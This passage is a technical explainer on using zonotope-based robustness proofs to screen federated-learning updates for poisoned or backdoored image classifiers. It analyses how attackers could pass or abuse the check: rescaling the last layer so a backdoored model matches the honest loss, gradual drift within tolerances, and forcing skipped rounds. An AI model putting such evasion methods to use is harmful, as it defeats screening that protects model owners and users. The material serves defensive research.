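Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ on the first 100 test images of each dataset, excluding those the network misclassified. The table shows the share of the remaining images for which each verifier proved that the prediction could not change. Some of the networks were trained with certified training, which builds a verifier's bounds into the training objective and makes the network easier to prove robust.

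| Network | Training | Bound | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, ReLU | Ordinary | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected, tanh | Adversarial (PGD) | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| MNIST, convolutional, ReLU | Certified | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| MNIST, convolutional, ReLU | Certified | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional, ReLU | Certified | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, ReLU | Certified | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

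The largest gap is on a network that uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLUs. DeepZ proved slightly more than DeepPoly on the convolutional MNIST network at 0.2, although Singh and colleagues describe DeepPoly as always more precise on their benchmarks. Each verifier proves some cases that the other does not.

Intervals take the least computation because they need only two numbers for each neuron. A zonotope needs a coefficient for every error term that reaches the neuron, and DeepPoly traces each neuron's bounds back through all earlier layers. On the convolutional networks in the table and one larger one, DeepPoly took between three and ten times as long as DeepZ, because zonotopes make better use of the many zero weights in a convolution. On fully connected networks, DeepPoly was faster. Zizzo and colleagues chose zonotopes as a compromise between precision and computation.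 Their networks are mainly convolutional, which favours DeepZ on speed.

Software has improved since then. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports running DeepPoly on networks with millions of neurons. But faster software still computes the same bounds, so they are no tighter.

### Why a failed proof is not evidence of an attack

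Suppose the model adds 0.2 to the first output instead of 0.3. The true minimum margin is now 0.2, so the prediction still cannot change. But the zonotope's lowest margin falls from 0.05 to −0.05, so the proof fails.

The zonotope reaches −0.05 when e₁ and e₂ are −1 and e₃ is 1, which corresponds to inputs of zero and logits of 0.2 and 0.25. For those inputs, the actual model outputs 0.2 and 0. The apparent error comes only from the part of the parallelogram that the ReLU never reaches.

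Now suppose the model subtracts 0.1 instead. Two zeros then give logits of −0.1 and 0, so the model predicts class 2, and this is a real adversarial example. The zonotope's lowest margin is −0.35, so this proof fails as well. The verifier returns "unknown" for both models, though only the first is safe. *VeriFlow* (2024) notes that verifiers based on abstract interpretation cannot supply a counterexample when a property is false.

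The size of the shortfall also doesn't show whether the prediction can change. Multiplying both of the safe model's logits by 100 would raise its true minimum margin to 20 but lower the zonotope's lowest margin to −5, a far larger shortfall than the unsafe model's −0.35. Such rescaling can make a shortfall larger, but it can't turn a failed proof into a successful one, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

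The experiments with DeepPoly indicate how often a true property goes unproved. Both verifiers are designed to be sound, so if DeepPoly proved an image safe, no permitted change could alter the prediction, even if DeepZ failed to prove it. On the fully connected network with ordinary training, at least 23% of the images were therefore safe but not proved safe by DeepZ. On the adversarially trained tanh network, at least 93% were. A server that treated each failed DeepZ proof as a sign of tampering would have suspected a network that nobody had attacked.

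Some proofs that fail at first can succeed with more computation. In the model that adds 0.2, the server can split the range of a in half and check each half separately. The lowest computed margin is about 0.03 for a between 0 and 0.25, and about 0.37 for a between 0.25 and 0.5. Both margins are above zero and the two halves cover every permitted input, so the property is proved. Splitting helps because each half gives the ReLU a narrower input range, which makes the parallelogram thinner.

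The server could also split on the ReLU, treating positive and negative q as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the enclosure is exact in both and the server recovers the true margin of 0.2. One unstable ReLU requires two cases, but n of them can require 2ⁿ. Complete verifiers can often rule out many cases at once, but the number they must check still grows exponentially in the worst case.

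### One image and one bound

A successful proof certifies the prediction for one input, at a given perturbation bound and all smaller bounds. The result can change quickly at larger bounds, as the next table shows for the earlier model that adds 0.3. The starting point is still a = b = 0.25, but the inputs can now go below zero when the bound is large enough.

| Perturbation bound | True lowest margin | Zonotope's lowest margin | Result |
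|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Proved |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Proved |
| 0.3 | 0.225 | −0.14 | Safe, but not proved |
| 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.76 | Prediction can change |

The zonotope proof works up to a bound of about 0.26, although the model is safe up to 0.45. At a bound of 0.5, an attacker could choose a = 0.125 and b = −0.25. Then p is zero and q is 0.375, so the logits are 0.3 and 0.375, and the model predicts class 2. The certificate at 0.25 is still valid because it does not cover this input.

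A server cannot choose a large bound just to be safe, because the enclosures become so loose that the proof fails for honest models too. The bound used in adversarial training is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. In the DeepZ experiments, one network was trained against changes of up to 0.3, but Singh and colleagues tested its proofs only up to a bound of 0.04, where DeepZ proved 95% of the properties.

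A certificate for one image also doesn't apply to other images of the same class, so a trigger that the proof rules out on one handwritten 7 might still work on another. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this property local robustness, in contrast to global robustness, which concerns every possible input. Global properties would be much more useful to a server, but they are hard even to specify for images. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, and no useful classifier can satisfy a rule that small changes never alter the prediction, because it has to switch from one class to another somewhere.

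To certify a prediction, Zizzo and colleagues prove that every input within the bound receives the same class, which could be the wrong one. A model that labels every image "7" would receive a certificate for every image at every bound. They therefore count an image towards certified accuracy only if the model also classifies it correctly.

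## How does certification screen a training round, and what did it catch?

A robustness proof covers one image, but a server has to accept or refuse a whole model. Zizzo and colleagues run DeepZ on a fixed group of held-out images, the certification set, and compare the results with those of the previous round. A training round then has five steps:

1. The server draws a quorum, sends it the current model, and combines the returned updates using the median.
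2. It measures the combined model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under PGD attack on other held-out images.
3. It runs the zonotope analysis on the certification set and computes two figures. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Certifiable loss measures how far the failed proofs fall short.
4. It accepts the model if each of the three accuracies is at least 90% of its previous value and the certifiable loss has changed by at most 10%.
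5. If the model fails any of these tests, the server skips the round, keeps the previous model and draws a new quorum.

The percentages are relative, so if PGD accuracy was 92.03% in the last round, the new model needs at least 82.83%. Zizzo and colleagues present these thresholds as a baseline for more sophisticated filters. They also assume that attackers join at random and so cannot lower the scores gradually over many rounds.

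### A verdict on the model, not on the clients

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) broadly divides defences into robust aggregation methods and filters that exclude suspicious clients before aggregation. Certification adds a test after aggregation. In a talk abstract on the speaker page *Dr Giulio Zizzo*, Zizzo describes analysing "a user's model updates", but in the 2021 defence the server certifies only the combined model.

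Testing the combined model is enough to protect it, because when attackers control the median, the combined model is the one they sent. It also takes one analysis instead of five. But the server cannot tell from a refusal which clients caused it, and the attackers can return in later rounds. At the 35% malicious share in the experiments, they could make the server waste nearly a quarter of its rounds even if every attack failed.

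After a refusal, the server could certify each update separately to look for the poisoned ones. It has the individual updates because it needs them to compute the median. Zizzo and colleagues do not try this, and it would be impossible under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation also rules out the median, but the server can still test the combined model.

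*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) offers a way to trace attackers without seeing individual updates. The server cancels a round if the model's average loss on clients' data exceeds 1.25 times the last approved value. It then multiplies every participant's reputation by 0.85, and clients with lower reputations are less likely to take part again. After a successful round, it multiplies participants' reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1, so honest clients who shared a round with an attacker recover.

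A patient attacker can also clear a penalty with one successful round. The penalty multiplies its score by 0.85 and the successful round multiplies it by 1.2, which gives 1.02, and the server caps this at 1. Assumpcao and Villas tested one attacker that sent random noise and another that reversed its gradients. These penalty and reward settings would barely affect the attacker in the 2021 experiments, which behaves honestly until it has a majority near the end of training.

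### How far a proof falls short

For an image with correct class y, let u_q be the highest value that the zonotope allows for z_q − z_y, where q is a wrong class. If u_q is below zero for every wrong class, the proof succeeds. The two measures are then

certified accuracy = share of images for which the largest u_q is below zero

certifiable loss = average over all images of max(0, largest u_q)

The loss formula adapts one from *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018), which used abstract interpretation to train networks that are easier to certify. A certified image adds zero to the loss, and any other image adds the amount by which its proof fell short.

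The three two-input models from the previous section can each stand in for one image. The model that adds 0.3 has a lowest computed margin of 0.05, so its proof succeeds and its loss is zero. The model that adds 0.2 falls short by 0.05, and the one that subtracts 0.1 falls short by 0.35. Certified accuracy is therefore one in three, and the certifiable loss is (0 + 0.05 + 0.35)/3, or about 0.13.

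Each logit's zonotope can have thousands of error terms, and computing another zonotope for the largest of the differences would take too long. Zizzo and colleagues instead subtract the logits' zonotopes in pairs, turn each difference into an interval, and take the largest upper bound. This loses no precision here, although they call it an approximation, because the subtraction has already cancelled the shared error terms and the largest of the separate maxima equals the maximum of the largest difference.

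### The experiment

The certification set was the first 1,000 training images of MNIST or the first 100 of CIFAR-10. Zizzo and colleagues chose these sizes so that certification would take about the same time on both. They used the next 5,000 images for the ordinary and PGD tests, and no client trained on any of these images.

Both networks were small. The MNIST model had two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and the CIFAR-10 model had four convolutional layers and two hidden layers of 512 units. If the convolutions used no padding, the MNIST model had about 4,500 ReLUs and the CIFAR-10 model had about 55,000. A CIFAR-10 image therefore takes more computation and is harder to certify.

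The experiments compared an honest, adversarially trained model with the two corrupted ones, one distilled and one backdoored. The distillation temperature, 100 for MNIST and 25 for CIFAR-10, was chosen so that the distilled model would match the honest model's score under PGD. In the tables below, the loss is an average of logit differences, so it has no upper limit.

| MNIST | Honest | Distilled | Backdoored |
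|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 98.78% | 97.23% | 98.81% |
| PGD accuracy at 0.25 | 92.03% | 95.22% | 94.10% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.1 | 91.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Certifiable loss at 0.1 | 0.15 | 8,500 | 50.81 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.15 | 33.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Certifiable loss at 0.15 | 2.72 | 20,000 | 96.47 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Certifiable loss at 0.25 | 32.96 | 44,000 | 202.43 |

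| CIFAR-10 | Honest | Distilled | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 72.71% | 78.35% | 74.70% |
| PGD accuracy at 8/255 | 40.24% | 44.17% | 32.47% |
| Certified accuracy at 1/255 | 60% | 0% | 41% |
| Certifiable loss at 1/255 | 0.13 | 2.1 million | 1.14 |
| Certified accuracy at 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Certifiable loss at 4/255 | 596 | 95 million | 2,300 |
| Certified accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
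| Certifiable loss at 8/255 | 5,400 | 370 million | 15,000 |

### Applying the acceptance rule

Zizzo and colleagues do not report the server's decisions round by round, but their tables are enough to reconstruct them. Suppose the honest model is the one the server accepted in the previous round, and a corrupted model arrives next. This assumption is reasonable because the attacker waits until training has nearly finished.

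On MNIST, the new model needs at least 88.90% ordinary accuracy and 82.83% PGD accuracy, and both corrupted models pass easily. At a certification bound of 0.1, the new model also needs a certified accuracy of at least 82.3% and a loss between 0.135 and 0.165. Both corrupted models fail this certification check by a wide margin.

The distilled CIFAR-10 model also passes the ordinary tests. The server again refuses it only because it fails certification, with a certified accuracy of zero at 1/255 against a required 54%.

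The server would reject the backdoored CIFAR-10 model even without certification, because its PGD accuracy is 32.47% and the minimum is 36.22%. The model also fails certification, with a certified accuracy of 41% against the required 54%. In the other three of the four cases, certification stopped a model that the ordinary tests would have let through. Each case is a single pair of models, and Zizzo and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs.

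### Did the proofs find the trigger?

A proof at 0.1 covers the stripes used as the MNIST trigger, so it must fail on any image whose prediction the stripes change. That would explain why proofs fail on the backdoored model for images outside the attacker's chosen class. But the proofs also failed on images in that class, roughly a tenth of MNIST, where the stripes push the model towards the right answer. Something other than the trigger must therefore have weakened the model or loosened the bounds.

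The evidence is even clearer on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy separates the models only at 1/255. The stripes have a magnitude of 6/255, so the proof at 1/255 does not cover them. The drop in certified accuracy from 60% to 41% must therefore be a side effect of how the attacker trained the model. At 8/255 the analysis covers the stripes but certifies no images for any model.

The distilled models may also have failed certification simply because they lacked adversarial training. The distillation procedure that Zizzo and colleagues describe does not include adversarial examples, and networks trained without them are usually hard to certify. If so, the proofs detected the loss of robust training, which is still what the server was checking for.

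A side effect is useful for detection as long as it reliably accompanies the attack. But a round with no attack could produce a similar one, for instance if several clients in the quorum did less adversarial training than the server requested. An attacker who knows about the check might also be able to train the model in a way that removes the side effect.

### Why certified accuracy fails at the training bound

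The MNIST clients trained against changes of up to 0.25, so 0.25 is the natural bound to certify. But the honest model's certified accuracy at that bound is zero. This part of the rule requires at least 90% of that accuracy, so every model passes it.

The zero is weak evidence about the honest model's robustness, because at a bound of 0.25 the enclosures are so loose that the proof fails on every image. PGD failed to fool the model on 92.03% of images at the same bound, so its true robust accuracy is between 0% and 92.03%. On CIFAR-10, the proof already fails on every image at 4/255, half the training bound.

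The clients could make higher bounds usable by switching to certified training. Zizzo and colleagues decided against it because it lowers ordinary accuracy more than adversarial training does and can also lower accuracy under PGD attacks. They considered certified training in a federated system an open problem.

The backdoored MNIST model's certifiable loss is about 340 times the honest model's at a bound of 0.1, 35 times at 0.15 and 6 times at 0.25. The ratio shrinks because loose enclosures contribute more to every model's loss as the bound grows, so the difference between the models matters less. A factor of six is far outside the 10% tolerance, so the loss still separates the models at 0.25.

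### Why the loss depends on the scale of the logits

Rescaling a model's logits changes its certifiable loss by the same factor without changing the model's robustness. Croce and Hein point out the same weakness in a common attack loss that also subtracts the correct logit from the largest wrong one.

This makes the distilled models' large losses hard to interpret. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment, distillation at the same temperature enlarged the logits by a factor of about 83. At a bound of 0.25, the distilled MNIST model's loss is about 1,300 times the honest one's. If distillation enlarged the logits by the same factor here, scale explains a factor of 83 and leaves a factor of about 16 unexplained. Zizzo and colleagues do not report the size of the logits, so the exact split is unknown. The zero certified accuracy at 0.1 is better evidence, because rescaling the logits cannot change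 whether a proof succeeds.

An attacker could exploit the scale in the other direction. Suppose the server certifies only at 0.25, where certified accuracy is zero for every model. The backdoored MNIST model has a loss of 202.43, which must fall to about 32.96 to pass. If the attacker multiplies the last layer's weights and biases by 0.163, all logits shrink by that factor and the loss becomes 33.0. Ordinary accuracy doesn't change. The PGD score might move a little with the scale of the logits, but it starts more than eleven points above the minimum, so the server would probably accept the backdoored model.

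Honest training can cause the opposite error. Once a model classifies an image correctly, training can reduce the cross-entropy loss further by enlarging the logits. If the logits grew by 12% in one round and nothing else changed, the certifiable loss would also grow by 12%, and the server would skip the round.

One remedy is to normalise the margin by dividing the shortfall by some measure of the logits' size. For the small model that adds 0.2, the two logits on the unchanged input are 0.95 and 0 and the shortfall is 0.05, so the normalised shortfall is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives the same ratio, 5/95. The unsafe model, which subtracts 0.1, has a normalised shortfall of 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. The safe model now has the smaller normalised shortfall at either scale.

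With ten classes, the gap between the two highest logits can be close to zero on an ambiguous image, and dividing by it would let a few images dominate the average. Croce and Hein's DLR loss divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits instead, which avoids this problem when only the top two are close. Zizzo and colleagues did not test how well a normalised loss would separate their models.

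The server should also certify at several bounds, because a low bound gives a clear signal that does not depend on scale and a higher one covers stronger triggers. Rescaling by 0.163 makes the backdoored model's loss match the honest model's at a bound of 0.25, but at 0.1 the loss would still be 8.3, about 55 times the honest value, and certified accuracy would still be zero. The low bounds add relatively little computation. On one convolutional MNIST network with about 35,000 hidden units, Singh and colleagues averaged 5 seconds per image at a bound of 0.1 and 17 seconds at 0.3.

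### How many honest rounds would the server skip?

Zizzo and colleagues do not report how often their rule refuses an honest model. Their tables compare nearly finished models, but this false alarm rate depends on how much the scores vary between successive honest rounds.

The 10% limit on the loss looks tight. At a bound of 0.1, the honest MNIST model has 86 uncertified images out of 1,000. These account for the entire loss of 0.15, with an average shortfall of about 1.7. Nine more uncertified images with similar shortfalls would push the loss past the limit, although certified accuracy would fall only from 91.4% to 90.5%. On CIFAR-10, which uses 100 images, about four more would exceed the limit. Each round uses five different clients with different data, so changes of this size seem quite possible without an attack.

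The limit also applies to decreases in the loss. As Zizzo and colleagues word the rule, the loss may vary by at most 10%, so the server would reject a model whose loss had fallen by 20%. Under that reading, reducing the loss to a tenth of its value would take at least 22 accepted rounds. Early in training, when a model improves quickly, the server might reject a series of good updates. It could reject only increases in the loss, but it would then need a normalised margin, because an attacker can always lower the loss by shrinking the logits.

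*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparable defence that gives some idea of the possible error rate of such screening. Its server also accepts or refuses the combined model each round, but without proofs. A validator compares the model's error rate on each class with those of recently accepted models and objects if the change is unusual. The validator can be the server, a random group of ten clients who vote, or both.

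On CIFAR-10, with each new model compared against the previous 10 or 20, a server validating alone refused 11% to 19% of honest rounds. At that rate, it would waste 220 to 380 of 2,000 rounds. When clients voted, with or without the server, they refused at most 4.3%. These rates were measured on a model that had already stabilised. Certification may do better or worse, but it also relies on one party's small dataset, as the server did here.

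Andreina and colleagues also warn that honest updates can look suspicious early in training, when error rates change sharply, and that rejecting them may delay convergence. They therefore tested starting the check after 500 rounds. Earlier updates go unchecked, but they found that backdoors planted at that stage tend to disappear as training continues. A server using certification could also wait until the certifiable loss has settled, then set its tolerance based on how much that loss has varied between honest rounds.

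## Can an attacker who knows the check pass it?

Zizzo and colleagues call the certification algorithm "unassailable", because no attack within the bound can change a prediction that the server has proved robust. But each proof can take seconds, so the server certifies only a small set of images, and the finished model will classify many others. An attacker who knows the check will therefore aim for a model that is robust on the certification set and weak on all other images.

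### The 2021 test

Zizzo and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker as much knowledge as possible: the aggregation rule, the honest clients' updates, the certification set and all the other images the server used for testing. The attacker started from a distilled model, which hides its gradients, and tried to match the honest model's certification scores on the server's images while keeping the hidden weakness. The researchers varied how many images the attacker had to match, then measured the model's real robustness on separate MNIST test images.

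In the first experiment, the server checked only certified accuracy at a bound of 0.1, and the attack worked. The model scored well on ordinary images, under PGD and on the certification set, but someone who restored the gradients could still fool it with changes of up to 0.25, the size the clients had trained against. The model stayed robust to changes of up to 0.1, so the check protected it only up to roughly the bound the server had certified.

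The second experiment used the certifiable loss at 0.25. The attacker could not match the honest loss directly and had to work up to it from smaller bounds. With 500 images to match, compared with 1,000 in the server's actual certification set, the optimisation stalled and had found no solution after 72 hours. On CIFAR-10, the attack never produced a working model.

Where the attack did succeed, matching more images also made the model more robust on the test images. This is probably because hiding gradients doesn't help a model pass a proof, so the attacker has to create real margins around hundreds of digits, and other people's digits look much like them. A backdoor fared even worse than distillation, because optimising for the certification scores destroyed it and left a robust model. Ordinary adversarial training on the certification images didn't help the attacker either. The model classified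 them correctly but still failed the proofs.

Zizzo and colleagues conclude that a server can "out compute" an attacker by certifying more images than the attacker can match. They leave open how many images that would take for a given network.

### How much does a failed attack prove?

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack needs to work only once, while proposing a defence implies that it holds against every attack. In the 2021 work, the defence's designers searched for a way to pass the check on two small networks and failed. This shows that one kind of attack is hard, but not that the check is impossible to pass.

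Attackers could take longer than 72 hours. Those who control the median can install any model they like, so they could prepare one throughout training and send it when they get a majority. Zizzo and colleagues suspect that the CIFAR-10 failure happened because their network lacked the capacity to meet two conflicting goals at once, and say that larger models may have it.

The search also left out a simpler attack, rescaling the last layer, which the previous section described. This attack needs no optimisation, and a server that checked only the loss at 0.25 would probably accept the rescaled model.

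Search methods have also improved. The 2021 attacker combined its goals in one joint objective. In *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Krauß, König and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual version, which gives each goal a fixed weight, is a weak test because someone has to find good weights by trial and error, and because it aims at exact values although most defences accept a range. Their method treats the defence's limits as constraints and adjusts the weights during optimisation, which made testing a defence about 15 times faster. The federated server's rule consists of such ranges, allowing three accuracies to fall by a tenth and a loss to move by a tenth. Nobody appears to have tried the newer method on this rule.

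The 2021 test was still fairly demanding by the standards of the field. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the review's own experiments showed that results on such simple datasets often don't carry over to harder ones. The review calls for tests under both simple and worst-case attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly treats tests with attackers who ignore the defence as only a baseline.

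Fenaux and colleagues have set one of the strictest standards so far in federated learning, using the fully informed attacker described earlier. They tested seven existing defences and broke all of them with at most four malicious clients out of 20. One client was enough against norm clipping, which limits the size of each update, and two were enough against a version of the median that first averages clients in groups. They describe their own combined defence as undefeated, but this again means only that its designers failed to find a successful attack. Their attackers are also always a minority, so the benchmark doesn't cover a malicious majority, the case certification is meant for. The 2021 attacker had full information and a majority, but was not tested with a strong independent search for attacks or on a larger network.

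### What a secret set would add

The server could avoid much of this contest by keeping the certification images secret and drawing them at random. It could then use statistics to say something about images it never checked. Let p̂ be the certified accuracy on n randomly drawn images, and p the certified accuracy the model would have on the whole population they came from. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

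p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is 4.605. With a sample of 1,000 images, the margin is √(4.605/2,000), or 4.8 percentage points. If the honest MNIST model's 91.4% certified accuracy at a bound of 0.1 came from such a sample, its certified accuracy on the population would be at least about 86.6%. With 100 images, the margin is 15.2 points, so the lower bound for the CIFAR-10 model, with 60% certified accuracy at 1/255, would be about 44.8%.

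The inequality does not depend on how the attacker trained the model, so it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. Suppose the server could certify an attacker's model on only half the population. To pass, the model must be certified on at least about 82.3% of the server's sample. With 1,000 fresh images, the chance of that is less than one in 10⁹⁰.

Drawing the sample of images after the updates arrive would make the check harder to pass, even for an attacker who knew the whole pool. Zizzo and colleagues' server holds 6,000 MNIST images that no client trains on. If it picked 1,000 of them at random each round, the attacker would have to prepare for all 6,000 and make nearly 5,000 of them certifiable, about ten times the number at which the 2021 attack stalled. The server would run no more proofs than before.

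The guarantee covers only the population the sample came from, so it doesn't extend to a hospital whose scans look different from the server's. It is also an average, so it can hide a failure in one class. If all ten digits were equally common and the honest model had 91.4% certified accuracy on each, a model with 0% on one digit and 91.4% on the others would score 82.26%, exactly the minimum. The loss check might catch this model, but comparing certified accuracy class by class would be a more direct test.

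Hoeffding's inequality also doesn't help at 0.25, the bound that matters most to these clients. Even the honest model has zero certified accuracy there, so only the certifiable loss is left, and the inequality needs a quantity with a known range. The server could create such a range by capping each image's loss at, say, 100. But the margin would then be 4.8, and the acceptance rule allows the honest model's loss of 32.96 to change by only 3.3.

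Fresh samples also add noise. On CIFAR-10, an unchanged model with a true certified accuracy of 60% would fail the 90% test in about 18% of rounds because of differences between two random sets of 100 images. On MNIST, the accuracy test would be safe, but the number of uncertified images would vary by about nine from one sample to the next. If their shortfalls were similar, about half of honest rounds would break the loss test's 10% limit by chance. The server can avoid most of this noise by certifying the old and new models on the same fresh sample, which doubles the work.

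### Why the bound fails for a known or reused set

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the choice of model doesn't depend on the sample. An attacker who knows the 1,000 images can train the model on them until they pass, and the score then gives no guarantee about other images. Zizzo and colleagues' certification set is easy to guess because it is the first 1,000 training images of a public dataset. They found that robustness spread to other images, which is encouraging, but they observed this in one network and the inequality doesn't imply it.

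A secret set loses its value more slowly, as it is reused. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with labels assigned by coin toss, so that no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. An analyst checked 10,000 meaningless variables against a held-out set of 10,000 examples, kept 500 that seemed to predict the labels, and tested the resulting classifier on the same set, where it scored more than 63% accuracy.

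In federated learning, an attacker can tell when the server has refused a model, because the server sends every participant the same model again. Attackers already use weaker signals. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attack that inspects each published model for signs that the last malicious update was accepted, then either disguises the next update more or makes it stronger, without ever seeing the server's rule. Against nine robust aggregation methods, it raised the backdoor's success rate by 47% on average.

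Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked out what this leakage costs. Their system tests each new version of a company's model on a hidden set and tells the developers only whether it passed. After H such answers there are 2ᴴ possible histories, and the developers could have responded differently to each. For the bound to hold whatever they did, δ must shrink to δ/2ᴴ. Applied to 1,000 certification images at 99% confidence, this gives:

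| Earlier decisions using the same images | Margin | Guaranteed certified accuracy if the sample shows 91.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 points | 86.6% |
| 10 | 7.6 points | 83.8% |
| 100 | 19.2 points | 72.2% |
| 1,000 | 59.1 points | 32.3% |

These are worst cases, and an attacker would find it hard to extract so much from single yes-or-no answers. The loss is also smaller when nearly all the answers are the same, because Dwork and colleagues count only the histories with a limited number of failures. If the server refused at most 16 of 2,000 rounds, the margin would be about 22 points, compared with 83 if any pattern of answers were possible. An attacker who provokes refusals therefore makes the certification set unreliable sooner and also wastes rounds.

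The server should also keep certification scores private, since it has no need to publish them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied public leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, where the error from publishing every score can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. They proposed publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

Replacing the images after a fixed number of rounds restores the guarantee, but it requires many labelled images. Renggli and colleagues need about 46,000 labels to measure a single model's accuracy to within one percentage point at 99.99% confidence. For 32 models, they need 63,000 if the developers never learn the results and about 157,000 if the developers learn each one. Using a new set for each model would take about two million.

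### Slow drift

The acceptance rule compares each model only with the one before, so attackers can degrade the model gradually even if the measurement is perfect. If they use the full 10% allowance ten times, certified accuracy falls from 91.4% to 91.4% × 0.9¹⁰, or about 32%, and every step passes. Ordinary accuracy could fall in the same way, from 98.78% to about 34%.

Zizzo and colleagues assume that random selection prevents this, but the attackers can agree on a target in advance and move towards it whenever they have a majority. With 35% of clients malicious, they have one nearly a quarter of the time. They don't need a long unbroken run of majorities, which random selection does make unlikely. Even at that share, the chance of ten in a row is about one in two million.

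Honest rounds between attacks would undo some of the damage, but the rule can block large repairs. The 10% limit also applies to decreases in loss, so if attackers have raised the loss over several steps, an honest quorum that repaired most of the damage at once would break the limit.

The loss limit slows attackers down. A first step that lowers certified accuracy from 91.4% to 82.3% roughly doubles the number of uncertified images, from 86 to 177 out of 1,000, but the total loss may rise by only a tenth. The average shortfall per uncertified image would therefore have to drop from about 1.7 to 0.9. An attacker can achieve this by shrinking the logits, unless the server normalises the margin. The loss can also drift upward. At a bound of 0.25, twenty accepted steps that each raise the loss by 10% are enough to get from the honest MNIST model's 32.96 to the backdoored model's 202.43.

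*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual attack of this kind that lowers a model's accuracy by a chosen amount, such as 10%, at a chosen speed. By default, a tenth of the clients are malicious. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves more generally that if a server treats every round in isolation, attackers can hide small changes in the normal variation between honest updates, and these changes add up until the model can no longer reach the best solution. The proof covers the median, Krum and Bulyan.

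Karimireddy and colleagues address this by averaging each client's updates over time, so that the noise in honest updates cancels and a persistent push stands out. This works when the same clients take part repeatedly. With 500 clients and five places per round, each client takes part about once in 100 rounds, which leaves little to average. They also show that if different clients can be malicious in each round, no method based on the updates alone can guarantee convergence. That result doesn't apply to a server with its own clean data, because it has information that doesn't come from the clients.

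The simplest way to use that information is for the server to compare each new model with a fixed reference, a saved model it trusts, instead of the previous round's model. Certified accuracy then can't fall below 82.3%, however many rounds the attackers take. The server should save the reference model and not just its score, so that it can certify both models on each fresh sample.

The server has to update the reference as training improves, because a model saved early sets a low standard. If the server used the best score so far, attackers could raise the threshold for everyone else. The honest MNIST model certifies 33.4% of images at 0.15. If attackers once got a model accepted that certified 60%, which they might manage with certified training, every later model would need 54%, and honest clients using ordinary adversarial training would probably never reach it. Using the previous round's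 model as the reference has the same weakness. A safer choice is a model that the server has tested more thoroughly than it can test models every round, and the server should change the reference only after another such test. Even then, a real change in the clients' data could make a good model look worse than an old reference.

### Attackers who only want rounds skipped

Some attackers don't need to pass the check. Pan and colleagues observe that most poisoning attacks aim at denial of service, which a malicious majority can achieve by sending random weights. The server then refuses the model and loses the round. Completing 2,000 useful rounds would take about 2,610 rounds at a 35% malicious share and about 2,017 at 10%.

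This is still better than accepting the random weights, since skipping a round wastes time but leaves the model intact. The server can also limit the delay by running the quick tests first. Random weights fail on ordinary accuracy, so the server can reject them without an hour of proofs. An attacker could respond with a model that, like the distilled ones, passes everything except certification, which would force the server to run the full analysis each time.

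The tight limit on the loss is meant to make the check more sensitive, but it may also let a minority of malicious clients force refusals. Suppose two of the five clients in a quorum are malicious and send a very low value for every weight. The median for each weight is then the lowest of the three honest values. Every weight stays within the honest range, but all of them shift downward, and on MNIST about nine more uncertified images are enough to break the 10% limit. At a 10% malicious share, two or more of the five clients are malicious in 8.1% of rounds, and three or more are in 0.82%. If such a shift usually triggers a refusal, attackers have about ten times as many chances to stop a round as they would if they needed a majority.

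## Does the proof hold on the hardware that runs the model?

The attackers considered so far all accept that a successful proof is true and look for a way around it. Zizzo and colleagues rely on the certification algorithm's soundness when they call it "unassailable". The soundness theorem is correct, but it describes a network that computes in exact arithmetic. Phones, servers and graphics chips use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the program that people run.

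### The order of a sum can change the prediction

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so it can represent 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. Suppose a model's two logits are

z₁ = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216  and  z₂ = 0.5

In exact arithmetic, z₁ is 1, so the model predicts class 1. A device that adds from left to right rounds the first sum back to 16,777,216 and ends with z₁ = 0, so it predicts class 2. A device that cancels the two large numbers first gets z₁ = 1. A proof that z₁ exceeds z₂ by 0.5 therefore holds in exact arithmetic but not on the first device.

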